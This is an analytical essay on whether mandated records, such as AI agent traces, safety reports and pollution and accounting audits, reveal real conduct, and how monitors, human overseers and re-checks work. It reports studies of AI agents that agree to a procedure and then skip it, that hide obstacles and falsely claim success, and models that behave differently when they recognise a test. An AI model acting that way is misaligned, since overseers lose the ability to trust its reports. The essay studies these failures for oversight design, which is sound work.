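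The city could have found out by asking employers, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the responsible city department. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls were sent to the wrong place.

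The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might not stand up to a full investigation, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The low number of complaints and violations was therefore poor evidence of whether employers were complying.

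The state laws on advanced AI avoid part of this problem, because a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic can't quietly decide it is exempt. But a regulator that waits for complaints would learn little about models a company uses only internally.

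## What a reader can learn from the record alone

A regulator that demands records instead of waiting for complaints still needs someone to read them and reach a verdict. Even if every record is accurate, that verdict can be worthless because there may be too much to read or the text may look the same whatever the agent did.

### How much one person can read

Suppose a company's AI agents finish 10,000 jobs a day and write 5,000 words of reasoning on each. (All figures in this example are invented.) Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day can read 90,000 words, or the reasoning for 18 jobs. That is 0.18% of the day's output, so the company would need about 556 full-time readers to cover everything.

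A random sample is enough to measure common faults. One reader would see 360 traces in a month of 20 working days. If 5% of jobs involved visible cheating, the reader would find about 18 cases and could estimate the true rate to within a couple of percentage points. But if one job in 100,000 involved an attempt to break into another company's servers, the reader would see an attempt about once every 22 years, even though the agents would make one every ten days.

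Choosing what to read helps far more than reading faster. Suppose the action log shows that 50 jobs a day contacted an outside server, and suppose all the break-ins are among them. The same person, reading 18 of those 50 each day, would find a break-in about every 28 working days. This works only if the company knows in advance what kind of danger to look for.

An AI model can read every record. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. That is roughly seven conversations a day, few enough for one person to read carefully. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. This is encouraging,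 but employees only report what they notice, so the comparison would miss any problem that neither they nor the monitor caught.

### An agent that agrees and then does something else

Even a reader with unlimited time might not be able to tell from the text what an agent did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) opens with an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files with a single batch command. Its reply looks fine, and the batch command appears only in the action log.

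Shin ran 2,031 sessions, nearly all on six models, and used the logs to score whether each agent had followed the procedure. The models were already old (GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025), so the compliance rates are a poor guide to how agents behave in December 2026.

| Instruction to the agent | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |
| Report on each file before going on to the next | 63% |
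| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read each file individually | 0% |

These models almost always wrote down their reasons but almost never masked the personal data. They would have complied almost perfectly with a law that required only written reasons. The 97% figure measures whether they gave a reason for each decision, not whether the reason was true.

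Shin blames training in which people compare models' texts without seeing the commands behind them, so that a helpful-sounding answer gets the same reward however the agent worked. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but no experiment in the paper varied the reward, so it remains a hypothesis.

The 0% compliance rate is less damning than it looks, because it comes from the default wording, which the paper gives as "check these files". Shin doesn't make clear whether the prompt also told the models to read the files individually. If it didn't, a batch command was a reasonable way to do the job. When the prompt explicitly said not to read in batches, four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Under the default wording, a single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Removing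 the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to about 75%. Shin calls the gap "structurally inevitable" under this kind of training, which is hard to reconcile with how easily most of the models changed.

### Nine readers and fifteen honest sessions

Shin also asked whether people could spot the gap by reading. Ten non-expert volunteers labelled 29 items as genuine, false or partial compliance. Shin excluded one volunteer, who had seen the logs, from the main result. The other nine, who saw only text, agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The agent had followed the procedure in 15 of the items, but the majority of the nine recognised none of these as genuine.

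The nine readers scored zero on the fifteen honest sessions, so their mistake was failing to credit honest agents, not being fooled by dishonest ones. A panel that distrusted every session would also have scored zero on these fifteen, while catching every false claim in the other fourteen. The headline figure covers only the honest sessions, so it can't show whether the readers' verdicts depended on the record.

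A score of zero out of fifteen isn't very unlikely by chance. If a majority means at least five of the nine, readers who picked one of the three labels at random would score zero about one time in ten.

Six AI models did the same task and averaged between 40% and 53%, with a best score of 60%. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing, but a model that labelled every item "genuine" would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 items were genuine. So the AI scores are weak evidence that the text contained clues to the correct label. A program that scored the action logs was right at least 95% of the time on the simpler question of whether the agent complied.

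### Whether the text varies with the conduct

Shin argues that better readers wouldn't help, because no observer, human or AI, can recover the gap from the text alone. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that analysis can't add information the data don't contain. If two agents leave identical reports but only one opened the files, nobody can tell from the reports which one did.

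The theorem is correct, but it applies only where agents write the same text whether or not they follow the procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents follow the procedure, and that 80% of those quote a detail from every file, compared with 20% of the rest. A reader who uses the quotations to judge which agents followed the procedure will be right 80% of the time.

Shin's proof gets a stronger conclusion by dividing conduct into two parts, the part that the text predicts and a remainder:

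remainder = what the agent did − the best prediction of it from the text

It then shows that the text carries no information about the remainder. This is nearly true by definition, since Shin has already subtracted everything the text could reveal. The proof also has to assume that the remainder is statistically independent of the text. In the example, following the procedure counts as 1 and not following it counts as 0. After a report with quotations, the best prediction is 0.8, so the remainder is either 0.2 or −0.8. After a report without them, the remainder is either 0.8 or −0.2. The possible remainders depend on the text, so the assumption fails.

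For any yes-or-no question about conduct, the assumption holds only if the text reveals either nothing or everything. Shin sets aside the second case as degenerate, and in the first the proof is circular. Researchers have to measure how much a text reveals, and the answer can differ between kinds of text.

A promise or a final report may look much the same whatever the agent does, because an agent can write "I read each file" whether or not it did. Reasoning written before an action is more promising evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. When about 90% of the borrowed reasoning was included, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs.

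*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar swap in which an agent had to decide whether to move files, some of them locked. When the small model Qwen3-8B received reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 39 of 114 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the actual history changed the model's action in at most two pairs. So the reasoning text and the model's conduct can vary together, which Shin's proof rules out.

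A checker may still struggle to use this. The same swap had little effect on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. When the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether a file was locked, the agent's move changed in only one pair. A checker would naturally look for those sentences, but the rest of the reasoning apparently had more influence on the agent's move. Traces can also contain performative reasoning, written after the model has in effect settled on its answer.

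### Overseers who can't oversee

Many laws deal with doubtful algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies for government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, others require that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make matters worse by justifying the use of faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

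Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants judged defendants before trial, with or without a computed risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. People also make the opposite mistake of overruling good advice.

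Green's main legal example is the case of Eric Loomis, who objected that a Wisconsin judge had used a secret commercial risk score in sentencing him. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores, provided that judges received written warnings about the scores' limits and didn't treat them as decisive. The court assumed that a warned judge could give the score its proper weight. If judges can't, the warning only makes the score look safer, and the judge gets the blame for an unjust sentence instead of the company that sold the software.

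The same could happen to an engineer who has to approve every action of a team of AI agents. The company can tell its customers that a person approved everything, and it has someone to blame if things go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control but warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, raised a similar worry that European rules on human involvement may provide only the appearance of oversight. The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act doesn't properly address two causes of this bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it.

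Green also discusses contrary evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the software's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. These workers had information from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they weren't judging the score by itself. This supports a narrower version of Green's claim, that people oversee badly when the machine's output is nearly all they have, as is the case for someone who reads only an agent's trace.

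Other researchers have responded by asking what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) answers the criticism that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems by arguing that the debate has never properly settled when oversight counts as effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an overseer from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. A tired engineer with an "approve" button and 300 unread traces has the power and the right intentions, but not the knowledge.

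Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also point out that a person needn't check each decision as it happens. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a developer looks for drift across thousands of them and a compliance officer can order retraining. This answers part of Green's argument, because people can often see a pattern across many decisions that they would miss in any one. But the paper offers a framework with no trial showing that it prevents harm, and it warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

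Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Officials could learn to write this justification in standard phrases too, but the demand for evidence makes that less likely, because a study of real overseers can show that the oversight doesn't work.

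### AI models as readers

An AI reader can read all 10,000 traces in a day without tiring, but people still have to review the traces it flags. Suppose ten of the invented company's jobs that day are bad, and the AI reader catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would send about 109 traces to a person who can read 18. The company could make the AI reader less sensitive, but it would probably miss more of the bad jobs.

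AI readers can also be too easily persuaded. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how AI judges marked another model's answers as right or wrong, with and without its reasoning. One test used 500 factual questions that Qwen3-8B got right only 23% of the time. The table shows the shares of wrong and right answers that each judge rejected, calculated from the paper's results. The last column is the difference between the two shares, calculated before rounding. It measures how much the judge's verdict depended on whether the answer was right.

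| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 35 → 10 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 58 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 46 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 62 → 48 |

The reasoning badly misled the weakest judge, which was marking its own model's work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the errors it had previously missed, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but it also began rejecting nearly half of the right answers. Its accuracy rose mainly because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more of them made it right more often. In a company where most jobs are done honestly, the same suspicion would produce a flood of false alarms. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from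 wrong ones by this measure. All four judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Tu and colleagues also tested what the judges were responding to. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts to interrupt the flow of the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. False facts had a larger effect, so the judges responded to accuracy as well as fluency. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, made every judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use one advanced model to check another, because a stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing.

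A stronger judge can use its own knowledge to catch a false statement about a song or a car maker, but that knowledge doesn't cover what an agent did on a company's computers. A single reader with the action log would catch the billing agent's cheating. Without the log, ten AI readers that passed the agent's trace would add little to the opinion of one, because all ten would have read the same plausible account of a rounding error.

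## Whether required records must decay

New York's stop forms, Ontario's surgical checklists and the Nimrod's safety case all satisfied the people who read them while revealing very little. A pessimist might conclude that every required record ends up like this, and that the reports AI developers now have to publish will too. The argument has five premises:

1. The producer controls what goes into the record.
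2. The checker judges the record and not the conduct behind it.
3. The producer gains by passing.
4. An informative record costs the producer more than an empty one.
5. The checker also gains from a clean result.

Therefore the record drifts towards whatever passes.

Required records can decay into ritual without anyone being dishonest. Staff reuse wording that was accepted last time, and a firm that spends heavily on its records can lose business to one that doesn't.

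The premise that producers gain by passing is nearly true by definition, because a check whose verdict affects no one is already broken. The other four are empirical and can vary from check to check. If an outsider keeps the record, the producer can change what it shows only by changing its conduct or tampering with the record. If the checker sometimes looks at the conduct itself, an empty record becomes risky. If an honest record takes no more effort than an empty one, a producer with nothing to hide has no reason to write the empty one. A checker who gains nothing from a clean result can still be fooled, but has no motive to let that happen.

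The conclusion is also milder than it sounds. Learner drivers drift towards whatever passes the driving test, and since an examiner is sitting beside them, what passes is mostly driving. Drift is harmful only where an empty record can pass. For a producer with something to hide, an empty record pays when

cost saved + gain from passing > chance of a re-check × loss if the re-check exposes it

If nobody ever re-checks, the right-hand side is zero and the empty record always pays. Several researchers have studied what happens when somebody does.

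### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. The rules described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) look strict on paper. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certificate every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

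But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them. The pollution board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

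All five premises were true here, with the auditor in two roles. The auditor was supposed to check the plant and also produced the record that the board had to judge.

In 2009, the researchers and the board took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them on new terms for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measuring.
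- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants audited on the ordinary terms, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges' readings put 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just inside the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table covers all the pollutants and is derived from the researchers' regression results.

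| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

On the ordinary terms, auditors passed about two-thirds of the readings that really broke the limit, so a pass was only about 1.5 times as likely from a clean reading as from a dirty one. On the new terms they passed about one dirty reading in seven, and the ratio rose to about 7. (Both figures assume that auditors never failed a clean reading, so they are probably a little too high.)

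Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants on the new terms. So the improvement came from the terms, not from better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear. The board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment, so it was willing to punish polluters when it had evidence it trusted.

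The new terms removed several of the conditions for decay at once. With random assignment and central pay, auditors no longer gained from a clean result. Repeat visits meant that the board didn't have to rely on the record alone, and the higher fee covered the cost of an informative record. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have failed alone. Without repeat visits, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency, and they couldn't afford to measure anything if the fee were too low.

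The second-year bonus was too small to make honest auditing more profitable than cheating within a single year. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and testing its samples cost about 26,000 rupees. An honest auditor on the top rate therefore kept about 26,500 rupees per plant, while one who invented every reading and accepted the lowest rate would have kept 35,000. They find signs that the bonus helped, but they also suggest that auditors had more to lose if the board took away their certificates.

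That fear was reasonable, because even infrequent re-checking is likely to expose an auditor who routinely falsifies readings. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies readings at one plant will probably escape, but for one who does it at fifteen plants, there is a 96% chance that at least one of those plants will be revisited.

False reporting didn't disappear. The experiment ran for only two years in one state, with money the researchers had raised, and it depended on a second team being able to put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney.

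### Inspectors who visit the workplace

The Gujarat reform changed the auditors' incentives as well as re-checking their work, while California only sent inspectors. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

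Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business or reduced employment, though their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

Levine and colleagues counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers must keep by law. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained that inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them. An inspected firm can then appear to become more dangerous because it has started writing its injuries down. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.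 Compensation claims avoid this problem because an inspection gives an employer no new reason to record them differently.

The study is good evidence about premise 2, that the checker sees only the record. Conditions improved when a checker looked at the machines and the people using them, at firms the agency had chosen at random. But nobody compared the visits with a review of the same firms' paperwork, so the study doesn't show how much worse a paper check would have done. Some of the benefit may also have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that employers hadn't noticed, which has little to do with catching violators. The sample also included only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

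The study's use of compensation claims is also relevant to premise 1, that the producer controls the record, because the most trustworthy evidence about these employers came from a record that served another purpose. Ranking AI developers by the incidents they report has the same problem as the injury logs, since the company with the longest list may be the one that looks hardest for incidents.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

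An AI developer's safety framework began as a promise that the company would monitor itself. American factories have made similar promises about air pollution. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which factories kept those promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it.

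Premise 2 doesn't hold under surveillance, because a regulator who visits often has sources other than the company's own account. The finding about threats fits premise 3. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, and the promise achieves that as soon as it is made. But companies that volunteer without pressure may have cared more to begin with. Regulators didn't assign surveillance or threats at random, so the study can't show how much either changed behaviour. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

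Volunteers' good results are also hard to interpret because the firms that join may be the ones already doing well. Levine told Congress about a federal programme whose members had injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a below-average rate was a condition of joining and staying in. Suppose 100 firms try the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some firms will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and because only those can join, the programme will look successful. Similarly, if careful developers are the ones that sign voluntary AI codes, their better conduct won't show that signing changed anything.

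### Who audits the auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so premise 5 remains true of them. After Enron, Congress left this arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Board's inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied whether criticism from PCAOB inspectors changed what auditors did. An auditor must issue an "adverse" opinion when a company's internal controls have a serious weakness. They calculated how often inspectors had found fault with each audit firm's work on controls, then looked at the opinions the firm issued afterwards, for the financial years 2010 to 2013, comparing each firm with itself over time. The predicted share of adverse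 opinions rose from 2.0% for a firm with few criticisms (the 10th percentile) to 5.2% for one with many (the 90th).

Auditors could try to please inspectors by issuing more adverse opinions, even if the extra opinions added no information. DeFond and Lennox tested for this and found that, after critical reports, auditors became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts for the same period really were materially wrong. They also found that audit fees rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those auditors were doing more work. Extra adverse opinions wouldn't have impressed the inspectors anyway, because they judged whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions beforehand didn't get better reports.

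The rise in fees is also evidence for premise 4. A more informative audit costs more, and somebody has to pay for it.

All auditors of American listed companies can be inspected, so none can serve as an uninspected comparison group. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) instead compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors are supposed to accept PCAOB inspection, but some governments forbid it. The auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported serious weaknesses and doubts about clients' survival more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began. Governments that forbid inspection may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

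These studies suggest that re-checking can improve a record even when the client pays the checker, but they don't show that the conflict of interest has gone. DeFond and Lennox cite research in which auditors who issued adverse opinions were more likely to lose the client. They also cite evidence that American audit firms lose little market share after a bad inspection report. In interviews, auditors said that their clients took little interest in the reports. Investors do seem to care, at least about the prospect of inspection. Chen and Conaway (2022), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, found that investors reacted badly when a country where a multinational had large operations blocked inspections, and well when such a country later allowed them.

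Re-checks work less well when people can see them coming. Large audit firms also inspect their own teams, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi) reports that teams can often predict which audits will be picked. They put extra effort into those audits, which makes a good rating more likely. Their effort returns to its old level after a good rating, but after a bad one they work harder on that client's future audits. The inspections therefore do some good, but the ratings reflect the firm's work at its best. The engineering colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced for their re-checks.

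### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

The table compares these arrangements with the way METR reviews AI developers.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary terms | The plant | The plant | The plant, or it faces closure | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new terms | The researchers, by lot | A central fund | The plant, or it faces closure | Engineering colleges |
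| US company accounts | The company | The company | The company, by law | PCAOB inspectors |
| METR's reviews | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR's donors | The developer, by choice | No regular arrangement |

METR has taken steps to make premise 5 false. It is funded by donations, and it can't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies or at those employees' direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it had not accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations. Financially, METR is more independent of the developers than the accountants who audit their books.

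But companies do give METR the free access to their models that it needs for its tests and research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a professional system of outside audits, warns that an auditor may still feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. An evaluator without access has very little to publish, so the need for access could influence evaluators as fees influenced auditors in Gujarat.

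The evidence from one company is mildly reassuring so far. METR has kept publishing its disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has still given METR more access. The terms are much better than they were in METR's first pilots. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR asked people not to describe that work as auditing. But Anthropic gives this access voluntarily, and a developer that expects a bad review can decline to have one.

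Pay also affects who is available to audit. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with the developers for staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, though disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's ordinary system also had certificates, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports, and auditors still passed most of the readings that should have failed.

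The premise that the producer controls the record is largely true of AI developers. Their staff write the safety documents, their software keeps the logs of internal use, and their training shapes the reasoning traces. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, notes that safety auditors in other industries often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the audited organisation's cooperation, and expects intellectual property and privacy law to create the same difficulty with AI. Customers are a partial exception, because a company that runs an AI agent on its own machines has an action log that the developer can't edit. Such logs could serve the same purpose as the compensation claims did in California, but they wouldn't cover a developer's internal use of agents, where many of the gravest risks are.

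Developers also gain by passing, because they can release and sell the model. An informative document is riskier for them than a bland one. It may help rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's study of research speed. In California, a precise promise in a safety framework also exposes the company to a fine that a vague one might avoid.

That leaves re-checking, where AI developers are furthest from the cases that worked. Nobody regularly repeats a sample of METR's work or of the developers' own tests. A second team could make visits like those in Gujarat. It could arrive unannounced, draw its own sample of transcripts from a developer's logs and compare them with the risk report, or rerun a few of the published tests on the same model. A developer that had left out its worst results would then run a real risk of being caught.

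A repeat test can only confirm that the first team reported its measurement honestly. Auditors in Gujarat made appointments, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. A model that recognises a test can likewise change its behaviour, and a second team would get the same flattering result. Rereading transcripts of ordinary work would help more, because the model produced them before anyone had announced a check.

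When Illinois begins compulsory audits in 2028, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The same was true of both the system that failed in Gujarat and the American company audits that improved. The difference was that American inspectors reviewed the auditors' work. They ask for proof that an auditor carried out each procedure, and they treat missing paperwork as a fault unless there is other persuasive evidence. If Illinois developers use their power to forbid note-taking and copying, inspectors may later find no record of what the auditor examined.

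A checker could also lose money when a clean result turns out to be wrong. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance would discourage companies from understating AI risks, since an insurer that believes them ends up paying the claims. They cite commercial landlords who put on new roofs to bring down rising premiums. This would completely reverse premise 5. But they concede that AI systems are hard for insurers to assess, and that a fault in one widely used model could affect many customers at once. An insurer also has little reason to worry about damage beyond its policy limit, and the catastrophes that worry lawmakers would exceed that limit.

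### Whether an empty requirement can fill up

A requirement that begins as a ceremony may later provide real oversight, as Power argued of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls. If he is right, a weak reporting law for AI could be worth passing because it may become effective over time.

The history of the American internal-control audits that DeFond and Lennox studied supports only part of this. From 2005 to 2009, adverse opinions became rarer. Companies may have improved their controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission suspected that auditors were missing problems. In one study that DeFond and Lennox cite, only 32% of companies that later had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time. Inspectors were already at work in those years, but in 2006 they concentrated on whether the audits cost too much. From 2010 the PCAOB told them to concentrate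 on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions, and the firms that drew the most criticism then began to find more weaknesses, a change that time and the presence of inspectors had not been enough to bring about.

Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for thirteen years when the experiment began, and they were still unreliable. They improved within two years after the researchers changed who chose, paid and re-checked the auditors. The old system already supplied certified auditors, a standard report and a legal duty to submit it. Building these from nothing would have taken much longer. An empty requirement can therefore still be useful if someone later reforms it.

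The usual reply is that an empty requirement makes this less likely, because people believe the problem is already solved. Mökander reports a concern among safety specialists that box-ticking audits create a false sense of security and so raise the risk of an accident. The judges Edelman describes accepted an employer's procedures as proof of fair treatment, so they had less reason to ask how the employer actually treated people.

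The empty audits in Gujarat didn't block reform, probably because nobody believed them. Before the experiment, the regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. A board that trusted its reports would have had no reason to let economists change the system. An empty record is therefore a bigger obstacle to reform when it is convincing. A lawmaker who reads a long, candid-sounding risk report and believes it has settled the matter will see little point in paying for inspectors.

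## How to test whether a record requirement still works

An organisation or regulator can test whether a record is informative or merely convincing by setting up cases where it already knows the answer, then checking whether the record, the verdict and the consequences change when the answer does. A lawmaker can't tell the difference by reading the record more carefully. The record, the verdict and the consequences each need a separate test, because rewriting a form won't help if the problem is that nobody acts on it.

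### Comparing the record with the conduct

The most direct test compares a record with a log that the record's author didn't write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) does this for AI agents. It sorts an agent's plan, final report and command log into the same six types of action, then compares them. An auditor can then count the claims that the log contradicts and the actions that the report leaves out.

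The comparison should include tasks that went well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even when a task succeeds, the report may misdescribe what the agent saw or what a file contains.

A company can't learn from published figures how often its own agents misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures users reported involved an agent misstating what it had done. Both figures are shares of cases where something had already gone wrong, so neither is the rate of misreporting in ordinary work.

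A log can also have gaps. According to the NYPD Monitor's *Thirty-Second Report* (2026), New York's count of unreported police stops omits any stop where officers never turned on their cameras. Test results should therefore report gaps in the log as a finding.

When no log covers the conduct, a tester can create known good and known bad cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks made impossible by broken tools or missing files, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. A company could run the same test on its own agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents report success on 48 of 50 possible tasks and on 32 of 50 impossible ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.64, or 1.5, so a report of success is very weak evidence that the agent completed the task. If they report success on only 4 of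 the impossible tasks, the ratio is 12.

Developers could test safety documents in a similar way. A developer could have some staff deliberately put a serious flaw in one of two models, then have its assessment team draft a report on each. If both drafts rate the risk as low, readers can't use that rating to judge whether a model has such a flaw. This would be expensive, but it is one of the few ways to discover that a report, though written sincerely, could only have reached one conclusion.

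### Whether the checker uses the record

A cheap first test is to find out whether the checker opened the file. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging who inspects which evidence and when. (Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, of course.)

The tester can also swap records between cases, so an engineer sees the reasoning for one repair beside the code for another. If engineers approve swapped pairs as often as genuine ones, their verdicts don't depend on whether the reasoning fits the repair. Swaps are easy to make and realistic, since the text comes from real work, but they are also easy to catch. An engineer might spot every swap by glancing at the file names and still miss a false statement in a record that belongs to the case.

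When bad cases are common, a more careful reviewer can judge a sample again. The NYPD Monitor's team judged 24% of frisks and 25% of searches in the last quarter of 2025 to be unlawful, while the supervisors who had reviewed them judged only 8% of each to be unlawful. A sample may contain no bad cases if they are rare, as attempts at sabotage presumably are, so the tester has to plant some.

### Planted faults

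Airports have used planted faults for years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, and screeners press a button when they notice it. The system then reveals whether the item was planted, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. A test of written records similarly needs someone to keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before anybody acts on it.

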